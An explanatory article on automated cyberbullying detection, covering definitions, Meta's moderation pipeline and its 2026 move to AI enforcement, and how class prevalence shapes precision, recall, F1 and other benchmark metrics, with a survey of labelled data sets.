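# Automated cyberbullying detection in social media text: what classifier benchmarks can and cannot show about live moderation

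## What cyberbullying is and how a text classifier flags it

Automated cyberbullying detection is the use of software to find bullying in online messages. Platforms and researchers use software because of the volume of messages. Users of Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, and Meta, which owns both platforms, employs thousands of reviewers.

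Most definitions of cyberbullying start from the psychologist Dan Olweus's definition of school bullying. In his definition, the bully intends harm, acts repeatedly over time, and has more power than the victim, who cannot easily fight back. Cyberbullying is then the same behaviour carried out through phones, social media or games.

### The three criteria and the neighbouring terms

*Perceived Severity of Cyberbullying* explains that intent separates deliberate harm from unintended hurt, and that repetition separates bullying from a single aggressive act. The imbalance of power separates bullying from a quarrel between equals.

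Intent to harm, an imbalance of power and repetition are all harder to establish online. Van Hee, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic detection of cyberbullying in social media text*, note that written exchanges lack tone of voice and facial expression, so a reader can take offence where the writer meant none. Power may come from anonymity or technical skill, which are difficult to measure. Repetition is also harder to judge, because a single humiliating post can reach a whole school once other people share it.

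Researchers disagree about how many of the criteria to keep. *Cyberbullying definitions and measurements in children and adolescents* found seven definitions in questionnaire studies. All seven include intent, four include repetition and two include an imbalance of power. UNESCO's newer definition of school bullying, quoted in *Causes of bullying among young people and protective mechanisms and preventative factors*, includes repetition and power but not intent. Menabò, Roga and colleagues (2026), in *How Italian Middle School Adolescents Conceptualize and Navigate Cyberbullying*, held sixteen focus groups with 220 pupils, most aged 11 to 13. The pupils stressed how fast and how far hurtful content spreads. Few mentioned repetition, and some said a single act could count as cyberbullying.

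The definition of cyberbullying changes what people count. Van Hee and colleagues cite a survey in which 11% of Flemish secondary pupils said that someone had bullied them online in the past six months, and another in which 72% of American teenagers had encountered cyberbullying within a year. The surveys differ in their questions and age groups as well as their countries, so the gap doesn't measure a real difference between Flanders and the United States. For their own labelling, the researchers chose a loose definition that includes any online content that is aggressive or hurtful towards a victim, even a single post.

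Two other terms recur throughout the research, and studies often use them as if they were interchangeable with bullying:

- **Cyberbullying.** For three weeks, four classmates write "nobody wants you here" under every photo that a girl posts.
- **Abusive language** is the umbrella term for insults, threats, harassment and hate speech, whether or not they form part of bullying. A stranger writes "you're an idiot" under a football video and never contacts the other person again.
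- **Hate speech** is an attack on a person or group because of a characteristic such as religion, race or gender. A user posts that the followers of a certain religion are vermin.

The categories overlap. If the four classmates picked the girl because of her religion and said so in their comments, the comments would belong to all three. Bullying can also contain no abusive words. If the same four people commented "lovely hair again" every morning, a list of insults would not catch it.

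In *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish cyberbullying from hate speech by target, time span and kind of harm. Cyberbullying targets an individual over many interactions and does that person lasting psychological damage, whereas hate speech targets groups and can usually be recognised from one post. They note that many computational studies nevertheless treat cyberbullying as offensive content in single posts, which leaves the time span out of the definition. A classifier's good result on hate speech or insults is therefore evidence about how well it detects bullying only to the extent that the bullying is visible in a single message.

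### One message through a classifier

A classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to belong to a class, such as bullying. Researchers usually build one by supervised learning, in which the program learns from labelled examples. They collect posts, and annotators mark each one as bullying or not bullying. The program learns from one part of the labelled posts, the training set. The researchers hold back the rest, the test set, to measure how well the program classifies posts it did not learn from.

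Take the message "nobody wants you here". In a simple linear classifier, training consists of finding a weight for each word or short phrase, so that the weights add up to a high total for posts labelled as bullying and a low total for the others. Suppose that training has produced a weight of 1.1 for "nobody wants", 0.3 for "you", 0 for "here", and a constant of −0.9 that applies to every message. The total is

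1.1 + 0.3 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.5.

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), converts this total into a score between 0 and 1, here about 0.62. To find out whether 0.62 also means a 62% chance of bullying, the operator has to check what share of messages with that score really are bullying.

The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. The system flags the message if the threshold is 0.5 but lets it pass if the threshold is 0.8. The people who run the system choose the threshold, so the same classifier can produce either result.

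This classifier's only input is the four words, so it produces the same score, 0.62, whether the girl's classmates write them for the third week running or her sister writes them to keep her out of the kitchen before a surprise party. Some researchers try to compensate by adding facts from outside the text. Van Hee and colleagues list users' ages, their follower counts, and the history of contact between two accounts. These can serve as rough proxies for repetition and power.

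Van Hee and colleagues gathered English and Dutch posts at random from ASKfm, a question-and-answer site popular with teenagers, and had every post labelled by hand. They also counted replies from victims and bystanders as signs of bullying, whereas most earlier studies had looked only for attacks. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which is related to the classifier above and flags a post according to which side of a dividing line it falls on. Its F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bullying that the system finds, was 64% for English and 61% for Dutch on held-out test posts.

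Newer classifiers are neural networks, which can take word order and the surrounding sentence into account. The most recent are large language models (LLMs), general text models that an operator can instruct in words, for example by supplying a platform's written rules, with or without further training. Running an LLM on every post is often too slow and expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which small, fast models screen every post and an LLM checks the unclear cases, such as sarcasm and complex harassment. Researchers can test an LLM the same way as the linear classifier, by comparing its flags with human labels.

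### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled texts on which researchers score and compare classifiers. Since every classifier is scored on the same texts and labels, a clear difference in score is a difference between the classifiers. Scores from studies that use different data cannot be compared this way because, according to Van Hee and colleagues, they also depend on the metric, the platform, the share of bullying in the data, how people labelled the data, and perhaps most of all how the researchers defined cyberbullying.

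Readers usually take a high benchmark score as proof that the classifier will find bullying about as well in unlabelled posts. That follows only if the new posts resemble the test posts and the labels match what the platform's moderator means by bullying.

To resemble a live platform, a benchmark must also have a similar prevalence, the share of all posts that are bullying. Some platforms instead report bullying as a share of all views, so a post seen by a million people counts for more than one seen by ten. Many research teams gather posts by searching for keywords, because a random sample contains little bullying to learn from, and then add harmless posts to balance the set. The benchmark's makers therefore choose its share of bullying, which may be very different from the share on a platform.

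### The path of a post on a large platform

On a large platform, the classifier is one part of a longer process. At Meta, a model first predicts whether a new post breaks a rule, and a separate enforcement system uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers (Meta, 2022). When the system deletes or demotes a post, nobody reads it first, and most of Meta's removals happened this way as of 2023. When the system sends a post to reviewers, the classifier only sorts work for people. A post with a low score stays up, and a reviewer may never see it unless a user complains.

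Meta has relied more on people to deal with bullying than it does for most other violations. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that bullying is highly personal and so harder for software to find unprompted. Meta's *How review teams work* uses possible bullying as its example of a post that goes to reviewers who know the relevant language and subject, and who can pass it on to specialists.

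The rules show why a message's text is often not enough to judge it. Under Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, protection depends on whether the target is a child, a private adult or a public figure. "Nobody wants you here" would plausibly fall under the ban on statements that support excluding someone. That ban applies automatically if the target is a private child, but a private adult has to report the message themselves. Repeated unwanted contact breaks the rules whoever the target is. The message doesn't show the girl's age, her complaint or what happened in the previous three weeks.

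Posts also enter the moderation process through user reports, which have become more important for bullying. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Meta decided to wait for a user's report before acting on bullying and harassment, and to focus its automated systems on illegal and severe material such as terrorism and fraud. But Meta explains that if its software can analyse a reported post, the software decides whether to act, with no human reviewer involved.

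The remaining cases wait in a queue for human reviewers. At Meta, software orders the queue by how much harm a post could do, how quickly people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules. Because a person still decides each case, an ordering error delays the decision, and an urgent complaint may wait behind many less urgent ones. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the next version of the classifier.

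When Meta decides against a post, it can take the post down, show it to fewer people, or put a warning on it. Meta's *Taking action* calls these actions remove, reduce and inform. Meta can also reduce the reach of posts that fall just short of the standard for removal. An operator can set a separate threshold for each action, such as a very high one for deletion without review and a lower one for adding a post to the review queue. The author can appeal a removal, and Meta restores the post if it finds that it made a mistake.

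During 2026, AI has replaced human reviewers in parts of this process. In March, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced a move to "AI-first enforcement", but only where new systems had consistently outperformed the existing ones in testing. Meta listed early gains on scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation but gave no figure for bullying. By June, LLMs had taken over about half of the year's requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the same report, adds that Meta was aiming for more than 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

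Reports conflict on how much people are involved in appeals. According to 凤凰网, human reviewers handle most appeals, and Meta leaves the final decision on disabled accounts to its staff. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, found that the only way to contest a wrongful ban is often through more AI. If so, a classifier's mistake can pass through the entire process without a person seeing it.

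In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down legitimate posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's reply that, on average in tests, the systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. These figures can't be compared directly. Meta's test averages include no separate result for bullying. The group counted only the cases that came to its notice, and its count gives no error rate without the number of correct takedowns.

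A test-set score measures how closely a bullying classifier's flags match human labels on a fixed collection of texts. People who deploy the classifier want to know whether the posts it deletes without human review are bullying, whether the worst cases reach the front of the review queue, how much bullying it misses and leaves victims to report, and whether appeals correct its mistakes. Which of these things can a test-set score show?

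## How accuracy, precision, recall and F1 depend on class balance

Researchers calculate nearly every benchmark score from four counts: the posts labelled bullying that the classifier flags, those it lets pass, and the same two counts for posts labelled harmless. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 bullying posts and 1,000 harmless ones, and a classifier flags 900 of the bullying posts and 50 of the harmless ones.

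| | Flagged | Let pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying (1,000) | 900 true positives | 100 false negatives |
| Harmless (1,000) | 50 false positives | 950 true negatives |

The usual metrics are ratios of these counts. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, list the standard formulas, which give the following results here:

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
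|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all posts that the classifier gets right | (900 + 950) / 2,000 | 0.925 |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are bullying | 900 / 950 | 0.947 |
| Recall | Share of bullying posts that the classifier flags | 900 / 1,000 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless posts that the classifier flags | 50 / 1,000 | 0.05 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.947 × 0.90 / (0.947 + 0.90) | 0.923 |

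F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. F1 can never be higher than the ordinary average, so readers can use that average to check a results table. A review by Philipo, Sarwatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cyberbullying Detection*, lists keyword and rule-based methods with a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.97. Those three numbers can't all be for the same class on the same posts.

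F1 can also be written in terms of the counts, as in *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence*:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

F1 does not count true negatives, which here are harmless posts that the classifier correctly passes. If the test set had 100,000 more harmless posts and the classifier passed them all, its accuracy would rise from 0.925 to 0.999 but its F1 would stay at 0.923. F1 is more useful than accuracy when bullying is rare, because a classifier cannot raise its F1 by passing the easy harmless posts that make up most of the data.

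### The same classifier on a million posts

Half of the posts in the example are bullying. The share on a real platform is far smaller, although there is no agreed figure. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) puts offensive language in general at less than 3% of social media content. In *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (2020), a majority of annotators judged only 0.7% of the sampled tweets to be cyberbullying, even after the researchers had filtered the sample. The example now uses a prevalence of 0.1%, or 1,000 bullying posts in a million, with the same recall (0.90) and false positive rate (0.05).

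| | Flagged | Let pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless (999,000) | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The classifier now flags 50,850 posts, of which 900 are bullying, so its precision is 1.8% and its F1 is about 0.035. Its error rates on bullying and harmless posts are the same as before, but there are now 999 harmless posts for every bullying post, so wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones produces 49,950 false positives.

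The consequences of low precision depend on what happens to a flagged post. If the system deleted everything it flagged, it would remove about 55 harmless posts for each bullying post. If it sent flagged posts to human reviewers, they would read about 57 posts to find one case of bullying, compared with 1,000 if they read posts at random. That is still a lot of work, but reviewers would find almost eighteen times as many cases for the same amount of reading.

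Accuracy on the million posts is 95.0%, higher than on the balanced test set. A program that flags nothing would reach 99.9%, because it is right about every harmless post, but its recall would be zero. For the same reason, a platform's accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the platform also publishes the prevalence of bullying.

The problem appears even in cyberbullying benchmarks where bullying is much more common than 0.1%. Ogunleye and Dharmaraj (2024), in *The Use of a Large Language Model for Cyberbullying Detection*, tested several neural language models on posts from the question-and-answer site FormSpring, about 6% of which annotators had labelled as bullying. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, had an accuracy of 0.96, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored 0.94 on the full data set. BERT's precision for bullying was 0.66 and its recall 0.63, so about a third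 of its flags were wrong and it missed more than a third of the bullying. RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, had a slightly lower accuracy of 0.95 but higher recall and F1 for bullying, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have meant picking the one that found less bullying.

### The prevalence formula

The precision at any prevalence follows from the recall and the false positive rate. Let p be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Bullying posts make up a share p of all posts, and the classifier flags R of them, so correct flags are pR of all posts. Harmless posts make up 1 − p, and the classifier flags F of them, which adds (1 − p)F wrong flags. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

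precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) derives the formula from Bayes' theorem and recommends reporting results for a range of prevalences. Williams tested an equivalent version on simulated data in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020). He measured a classifier on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, then used the formula to predict its precision with only 500 positives. The prediction closely matched the measured precision.

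The table below applies the formula to the classifier from the example and to a more cautious one. The cautious classifier finds only 60% of bullying but wrongly flags just one harmless post in a thousand, the same two rates that Brabec and colleagues use in an illustration. It could be the same program as the first, with a higher threshold.

| Prevalence | Precision, example classifier | F1, example classifier | Precision, cautious classifier | F1, cautious classifier |
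|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.923 | 99.8% | 0.750 |
| 10% | 66.7% | 0.766 | 98.5% | 0.746 |
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.263 | 85.8% | 0.706 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.035 | 37.5% | 0.462 |

The example classifier easily outperforms the cautious one on a balanced benchmark, but at 1% prevalence the cautious one has more than twice its F1. Brabec and colleagues warn that a change in prevalence can reverse a ranking in this way, and that researchers could exploit this by choosing a class balance that favours their own method. An F1 leaderboard therefore ranks classifiers for the prevalence of its test set, and a platform with a different prevalence may need a different classifier.

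The formula also helps separate the effect of class balance from other differences between two results. Ogunleye and Dharmaraj assembled a second, balanced data set from FormSpring and Twitter posts, and on it BERT's F1 for bullying rose from 0.64 to 0.86. BERT's false positive rate on FormSpring was about 2%. If that rate and recall stayed the same, balancing the classes equally would raise F1 to about 0.76. The remaining increase of about 0.10 must come from something else, such as the different posts or the balanced training data. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the FormSpring recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 3%.

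For nine out of ten flags to be right at 0.1% prevalence, with recall still at 0.90, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one false flag per 10,000 harmless posts. That is 500 times lower than in the example. Better recall would hardly help, because even if the example classifier found every bullying post, its precision would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

A false positive rate that low is also hard to measure. Brabec and colleagues point out that at a rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 negative test cases yield only about ten false positives, so a few more or fewer change the estimate considerably. The balanced test set in the example has only 1,000 harmless posts. If a new classifier flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At 0.1% prevalence and a recall of 0.90, that rate would give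 a precision of about 23%, so most of the classifier's flags would be wrong.

Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding test posts to make the class balance match the platform's. They took a large set of test images in which one in a thousand showed one kind of lizard, and discarded random negatives until the share was one in a hundred. They repeated this thirty times, and the measured precision varied considerably between the reduced sets. Keeping all the test images and adjusting the result with the formula gave a steadier estimate.

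### When the false positive rate changes too

The formula assumes that R and F stay fixed while p changes. In Brabec and colleagues' description of the problem, the mix of positive and negative cases may change, but the cases within each class must come from the same distribution as before. The formula works on a platform only if the platform's harmless posts are as hard to classify as those in the benchmark.

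Harmless posts on a live platform are probably easier to classify, on average, than those in a benchmark built by keyword search. A search for insults also returns harmless posts that contain them, such as jokes between friends or complaints about a referee, and these become the benchmark's negatives. A random sample of a platform contains many more posts about everyday topics such as lunch, which few classifiers would mistake for bullying.

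The false positive rate depends on how testers pick the negatives, as a benchmark from another field shows. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tested five methods for deciding whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. On random pairs of unrelated names, all five had a false positive rate of 0.0%. On unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 6.5%. Company names are not conversations, so these figures do not carry over to bullying detection.

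If the false positive rate in the worked example fell tenfold on ordinary posts, to 0.5%, precision at 0.1% prevalence would be 15%. If it fell a hundredfold, to 0.05%, precision would be 64%, and about a third of the flags would still be wrong. The worked example's precision of 1.8% may therefore be much too pessimistic for a classifier whose benchmark used difficult negatives.

Evidence also suggests that easy negatives can't be relied on to keep precision high. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate speech classifiers on a representative day of Twitter posts and found that many of the highest-scoring posts were offensive but not hateful. Such posts were much more common than hate speech, which reduced precision. A bullying classifier faces a similar difficulty with friendly swearing and with rude remarks that target nobody. Thousands of easy posts lower the average false positive rate, but the confusing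 posts still receive some of the highest scores.

Recall may also change. A benchmark built by searching for insults contains bullying that uses insults, and a classifier that does well on such posts may miss bullying without them, such as four classmates writing "lovely hair again" to another student every morning. Adjusting for prevalence does not correct for bullying that the benchmark left out.

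An operator can partly check, without labelling any posts, whether the benchmark's 5% false positive rate holds on live posts. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that precision equals recall times prevalence, divided by the share of posts that the classifier flags. The operator can measure that share by running the classifier on live posts. If it flags about 5%, the false positive rate is close to the benchmark's. If it flags only 0.6%, the false positive rate can't be higher than about 0.6%, and precision is likely to be well above 1.8%. To calculate precision this way, the operator still needs an estimate of prevalence and has to trust the benchmark's recall. Tests on labelled random samples of posts avoid both problems.

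### When most of the test set is bullying

Class balance can also distort scores in the opposite direction. *Chinese Cyberbullying Detection* (2025) describes a widely used Twitter data set that has five classes of cyberbullying (age, ethnicity, gender, religion and other) and one of harmless tweets, with about 8,000 tweets in each. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (2025) still used the set and gives its total as 47,692 posts.

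If a researcher merges the five bullying classes into one, bullying makes up five sixths of the data. A program that flags every tweet then has a precision of 83%, a recall of 100%, an accuracy of 83%, an F1 of 0.91 and a false positive rate of 100%. The fairly good classifier from the worked example, with its recall of 0.90 and false positive rate of 0.05, would score an F1 of 0.94 on the same tweets, only 0.03 higher than a program that can't tell bullying from anything else.

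F1 fails here because it ignores true negatives, which is also what makes it useful when bullying is rare. If harmless tweets are the positive class instead, the program that flags everything has an F1 of zero.

The baseline depends on the task as well as the data. If a classifier has to choose among all six classes, always giving the same answer is right only about 17% of the time, so 83% accuracy would be far above the baseline. Researchers can also restore the balance after merging classes. Ogunleye and Dharmaraj merged the five bullying classes and added FormSpring posts, which produced a set of 19,553 bullying and 19,526 non-bullying posts. Flagging every post in that set as bullying gives an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0.67.

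Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)* that accuracy and F1 can be badly inflated on unbalanced data. They recommend the MCC, which uses all four counts to measure the correlation between labels and predictions. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores about zero. Opitz notes that the MCC still depends on prevalence. For the classifier in the worked example, it is 0.85 on the balanced test set and 0.12 on the million posts.

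### Micro and macro averages

Precision, recall and F1 describe one class at a time. Papers often combine the scores for several classes into one number, and the method they use matters a great deal when one class is rare.

A micro average adds up the counts for all classes and then calculates the metric once. If each post has exactly one label and the average includes every class, micro-F1 equals accuracy, because every mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. For example, flagging a harmless post is a false positive for the bullying class and a false negative for the harmless class. Total false positives therefore equal total false negatives, so micro precision, micro recall and micro-F1 all equal the share of posts classified correctly. On the balanced test set, the classifier gets 1,850 posts right and 150 wrong, so micro-F1 is 2 × 1,850 / (2 × 1,850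 + 150 + 150) = 0.925.

A macro average is the plain mean of a metric's values for each class, so a class with 50 posts counts as much as one with 50,000. Researchers use "macro-F1" for two calculations. Most average the F1 scores of the classes, but others average precision and recall over the classes first, then take the harmonic mean of those two averages. Opitz cites a proof that the results can differ by as much as 0.5. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores in proportion to the size of each class, so it comes out close to accuracy.

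On a balanced test set, it makes almost no difference which one a paper reports. On the million posts it makes an enormous difference:

| Score for the example classifier | 2,000 balanced posts | A million posts, 0.1% bullying |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for the bullying class | 0.923 | 0.035 |
| Macro-F1, mean of the class F1 scores | 0.925 | 0.505 |
| Macro-F1, from averaged precision and recall | 0.926 | 0.656 |
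| Micro-F1 (accuracy) | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.925 | 0.973 |

A paper could truthfully report any number in the right-hand column as "F1". Opitz read 42 papers that describe shared tasks, competitions in which research teams classify the same texts. Fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric, and nearly three quarters gave either no reason for choosing it or an empty one, such as that it was standard. One team discovered too late that it had developed its system for a version of macro-F1 that the organisers did not use.

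Readers can sometimes work out which F1 a paper reports from its other figures. *Is More Data Better?* (2022) tested a simple rule that calls a text abusive if more than 5% of its words are on a keyword list. On Wikipedia comments the rule reached an F1 of 69%, although it missed 71.8% of the abuse. With a recall of 28.2%, the F1 for the abusive class can't exceed 44% even if every flagged comment is abusive, so the 69% must be some kind of average. The paper gives a false positive rate of 0.5%, and about 12% of comments are attacks in the Wikipedia data listed by Philipo and colleagues. Those figures give an F1 of about 43% for abuse and 95% for harmless comments, and the mean of the two is 69%.

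Micro averages affected how researchers judged progress in detecting hate speech in the 2010s. Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, observed that most earlier studies had reported only these averages. They tested three existing methods and two new neural networks on seven Twitter data sets and reported results for each class. In one set of 24,783 tweets, 5.8% were hateful, so a program that flagged nothing would have had a micro-F1 of 0.94. Their best network also had a micro-F1 of 0.94, but its F1 was 0.97 for the non-hateful tweets and only 0.30 for the hateful ones.

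The micro average also hid improvements. In another of the data sets, about 90 tweets, or 1.4% of the total, were racist. The new network raised the F1 for racism from 0.41, the best result of the older methods, to 0.54, but micro-F1 rose only from 0.92 to 0.93. The size of the improvement for racism is uncertain because the set contained so few racist tweets.

The networks in that study are long out of date, and its scores are for hate speech, so the 0.30 is no guide to how well a current classifier finds bullying. The arithmetic still applies to any rare class. BERT's results on FormSpring show the same pattern, with an F1 of 0.98 for harmless posts and 0.64 for bullying.

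Macro recall, the mean of the recall for each class, is the one common average that does not depend on prevalence. Opitz considers it a good choice when researchers don't know what class balance to expect in use. In the worked example, it is 0.925, the mean of 0.90 and 0.95, on both the balanced set and the million posts. This stability makes it suitable for comparing classifiers across data sets, but it also means that macro recall cannot be used to detect that 98% of the flags are wrong.

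### Average precision

All the metrics so far describe a classifier at one threshold. Since the operator can move the threshold, researchers often want to score the classifier's whole ranking. They lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall at each step, and measure the area under the curve, which is called the average precision.

Suppose a classifier ranks five posts by score, and the two bullying posts come first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first bullying post, because the only post so far is bullying, and 0.5 at the second, because two of the first four posts are. The average precision is the mean of these two values, 0.75.

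Saito and Rehmsmeier explain that a random ranking has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, the share of examples that are positive. An average precision of 0.50 is therefore no better than chance on a balanced benchmark, but it would be 500 times the chance level on posts with 0.1% bullying. Brabec and colleagues found that a change in prevalence can even change which of two classifiers has the higher average precision.

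Many papers report the area under the ROC curve instead. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, so prevalence doesn't affect it, and a random ranking scores 0.5 whatever the class balance. Saito and Rehmsmeier warn that this area can make a classifier look reliable on unbalanced data when it isn't. The example classifier has a recall of 0.90 at a false positive rate of 0.05, which puts it near the ideal corner of the plot whether its precision is 95% or 2%.

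### Which metric to use for which question

The right metric depends on what the operator wants to know, and its value means little without comparison to the score a no-skill classifier could get.

| Question | Metric | Does it change with prevalence? | Score without skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the posts that the system deletes really bullying? | Precision at the deletion threshold | Yes | The prevalence, if it flags at random |
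| How much of the bullying does it find? | Recall | No | 1.0, if it flags everything |
| How many harmless posts does it wrongly flag? | False positive rate | No | 0, if it flags nothing |
| Does one threshold give both good precision and good recall? | F1 for the bullying class | Yes | 0.67 at 50% prevalence and 0.002 at 0.1%, if it flags everything |
| Do bullying posts come before harmless ones in the review queue? | Average precision | Yes | About the prevalence |
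| How well does it recognise each class, whatever the balance? | Macro recall | No | 0.5 with two classes |
| What share of all its decisions are right? | Accuracy, or micro-F1 | Yes | The share of the larger class |

Recall and the false positive rate are the most useful pair for a benchmark to report, because anyone who knows the prevalence of bullying on their platform can calculate precision from them. Many papers report only F1 or accuracy, which isn't enough to calculate both rates.

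Each of these metrics counts every post equally. A serious threat and a mild insult each count as one true positive if the system flags them and one false negative if it does not. An operator can use average precision to check whether bullying ranks ahead of harmless posts in the queue, but needs severity labels to check whether the worst cases come first. If a platform measures prevalence by views, it also has to weight each post by its views before applying the formula, since a classifier may do better or worse on widely viewed posts.

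## What the labelled data sets contain

Researchers calculate precision, recall and F1 by comparing a classifier's flags with labels they assume are correct. A recall of 0.90 means the classifier found 90% of the posts that annotators, following their instructions, marked as positive. Whether those posts were bullying depends on how the researchers made the data set.

### How researchers make a data set

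Researchers choose a platform, select posts from it, write a guide that defines the label, have annotators apply the guide, and combine the annotators' answers, usually by majority vote.

Researchers often choose a platform because they can get access to its data. *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection* (2019) notes that records of online interactions have commercial value and that platforms often keep them off-limits. Philipo and colleagues describe Twitter as the one large platform that gave researchers fairly free access. It is also the only platform that supplied more than one of the ten public data sets that Yi and Zubiaga (2022) reviewed. Researchers gathered all ten by crawling websites or through Twitter's data interface, so a classifier could do well on all of them without being tested on a single message from a private class group chat.

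Random sampling gives the most representative posts, but it is expensive. Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter, in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, paid three workers 12 cents each to label each tweet. If 0.1% of tweets were bullying, a random sample would cost about $360 in pay for every bullying tweet found. Most teams therefore find likely candidates with a keyword search or an existing classifier.

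Collecting posts by keyword search affects what a data set contains. Van Hee and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter data set collected by searching for "bully", "bullied" and "bullying". The search returned many reports of bullying, such as a passenger's account of a fight on a train, and missed any bullying that did not use those words.

A data set filtered with a classifier inherits the limits of the data used to train that classifier. Ziems and colleagues began with 1.3 million tweets, kept the 280,301 original English ones that mentioned another user, and then narrowed these to the 9,803 that a ready-made classifier flagged as hateful or offensive. That classifier had learned from tweets that other researchers had found with a lexicon of hateful words, as *In Data We Trust* (Madukwe, Gao and Xue, 2020) explains. A tweet such as "Lovely hair again" would have had little chance of passing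 the filter, even if the same four people sent it repeatedly.

Posts also disappear before anyone can label them. By the time Ziems and colleagues recruited annotators, 2,906 of the 9,803 flagged tweets were inaccessible because the tweets were gone or Twitter had locked or suspended the accounts. If the worst tweets disappear fastest, the remaining ones are milder than what users saw. Tweets also disappear after a data set is published. Madukwe and colleagues tried to download a set of 80,000 tweets labelled for abuse and hate speech, published as ID numbers, and recovered only 18,943. An earlier team had recovered 69,000, but the hateful share had already fallen from 7.5% to 4%. Two teams that report scores on the same set may therefore have tested on different tweets.

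Whether a flag is scored as correct depends on the labelling guide. Van Hee and colleagues counted replies from victims and bystanders as signs of bullying, and their annotators marked 165 defensive passages in the English test set, compared with 345 insults and 12 threats. A classifier that flags a victim's reply therefore scores a true positive. The flag is useful if a moderator then reads the conversation, but a system that deletes flagged posts would delete the victim's reply. The guide for a set of MySpace conversations classes "flaming" as cyberbullying, although it describes flaming as a heated argument with no clear bully or victim.

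Annotators differ in their training and in how much of the conversation they see. Van Hee and colleagues used trained linguists and showed them the original conversation where possible. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The linguists reached 0.59 for English and 0.69 for Dutch. Agreement was much lower for some kinds of bullying, such as defamation in English, where it was 0.15, compared with 0.65 for threats.

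Suppose that two annotators each mark 5% of posts as bullying. They would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of posts by chance, and a kappa of 0.59 would mean that they agree on 96.1%. Most of that agreement is on posts that neither marks as bullying. When one annotator marks a post as bullying, the other does so only 61% of the time, so scoring one against the other would give an F1 of 0.61. The classifier of Van Hee and colleagues scored 0.64 against the English labels, so it may already match those labels about as well as a second annotator would.

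A majority vote hides disagreement between annotators. A post that one of three annotators called bullying gets the same label as a post that none of them did, and flagging either one counts as a false positive. Voting can also make bullying look rarer. If three annotators each marked 10% of posts independently, only 2.8% of posts would receive two or more votes.

### The main sets compared

Yi and Zubiaga give the figures below for FormSpring, MySpace, Instagram, Vine and Wikipedia. The other figures come from the researchers who made the data sets.

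| Data set | Unit | Size | Share positive | What "positive" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormSpring, 2011 | Question-and-answer post | 12,773 | 8% | Crowd workers called it bullying, without a rigorous definition |
| MySpace, 2011 | Window of ten posts in a thread | 4,813 | 21% | Most of three research assistants saw bullying in the window |
| Instagram, 2015 | Image with its comments | 2,218 | 29% | Five crowd workers' combined answer, using a definition with repetition and power |
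| Vine, 2015 | Video with its comments | 970 | 31% | As for Instagram |
| Wikipedia talk pages, 2017 | Comment | 115,864 | 11% | A personal attack |
| ASKfm, English, 2018 | Post | 113,698 | 4.7% | Any sign of bullying, including replies from victims and bystanders |
| Balanced tweet set, 2020 | Tweet | 48,000 | 83% if the classes are merged | An earlier set's label, or a match with a keyword search |
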